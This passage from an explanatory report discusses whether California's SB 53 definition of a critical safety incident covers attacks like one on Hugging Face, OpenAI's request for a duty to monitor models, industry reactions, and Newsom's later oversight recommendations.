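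The Hugging Face attack would plainly fit that description, which does not require injury or a billion dollars of damage. But *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the proposal as a duty to monitor models, which goes beyond the existing reporting rules. To make such attacks reportable, lawmakers would also need to change the definition of a critical safety incident or add a new reporting duty.

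The request was a change of direction for OpenAI, which did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established companies if the rules eventually covered smaller ones. He also said the protections might be necessary as models become more capable. Calvin welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

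The request came in the last days of California's legislative session and does not appear to have succeeded before the session ended. In September, Newsom was still seeking advice on how to widen incident reporting. The recommendations that followed in November go beyond reporting to include safety and security standards and ongoing oversight requirements for developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

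If lawmakers required developers to report attacks that injure nobody, a federal rule that covered a loss of control only when someone was hurt would probably fail California's equivalence test, even if it had met that test the year before.
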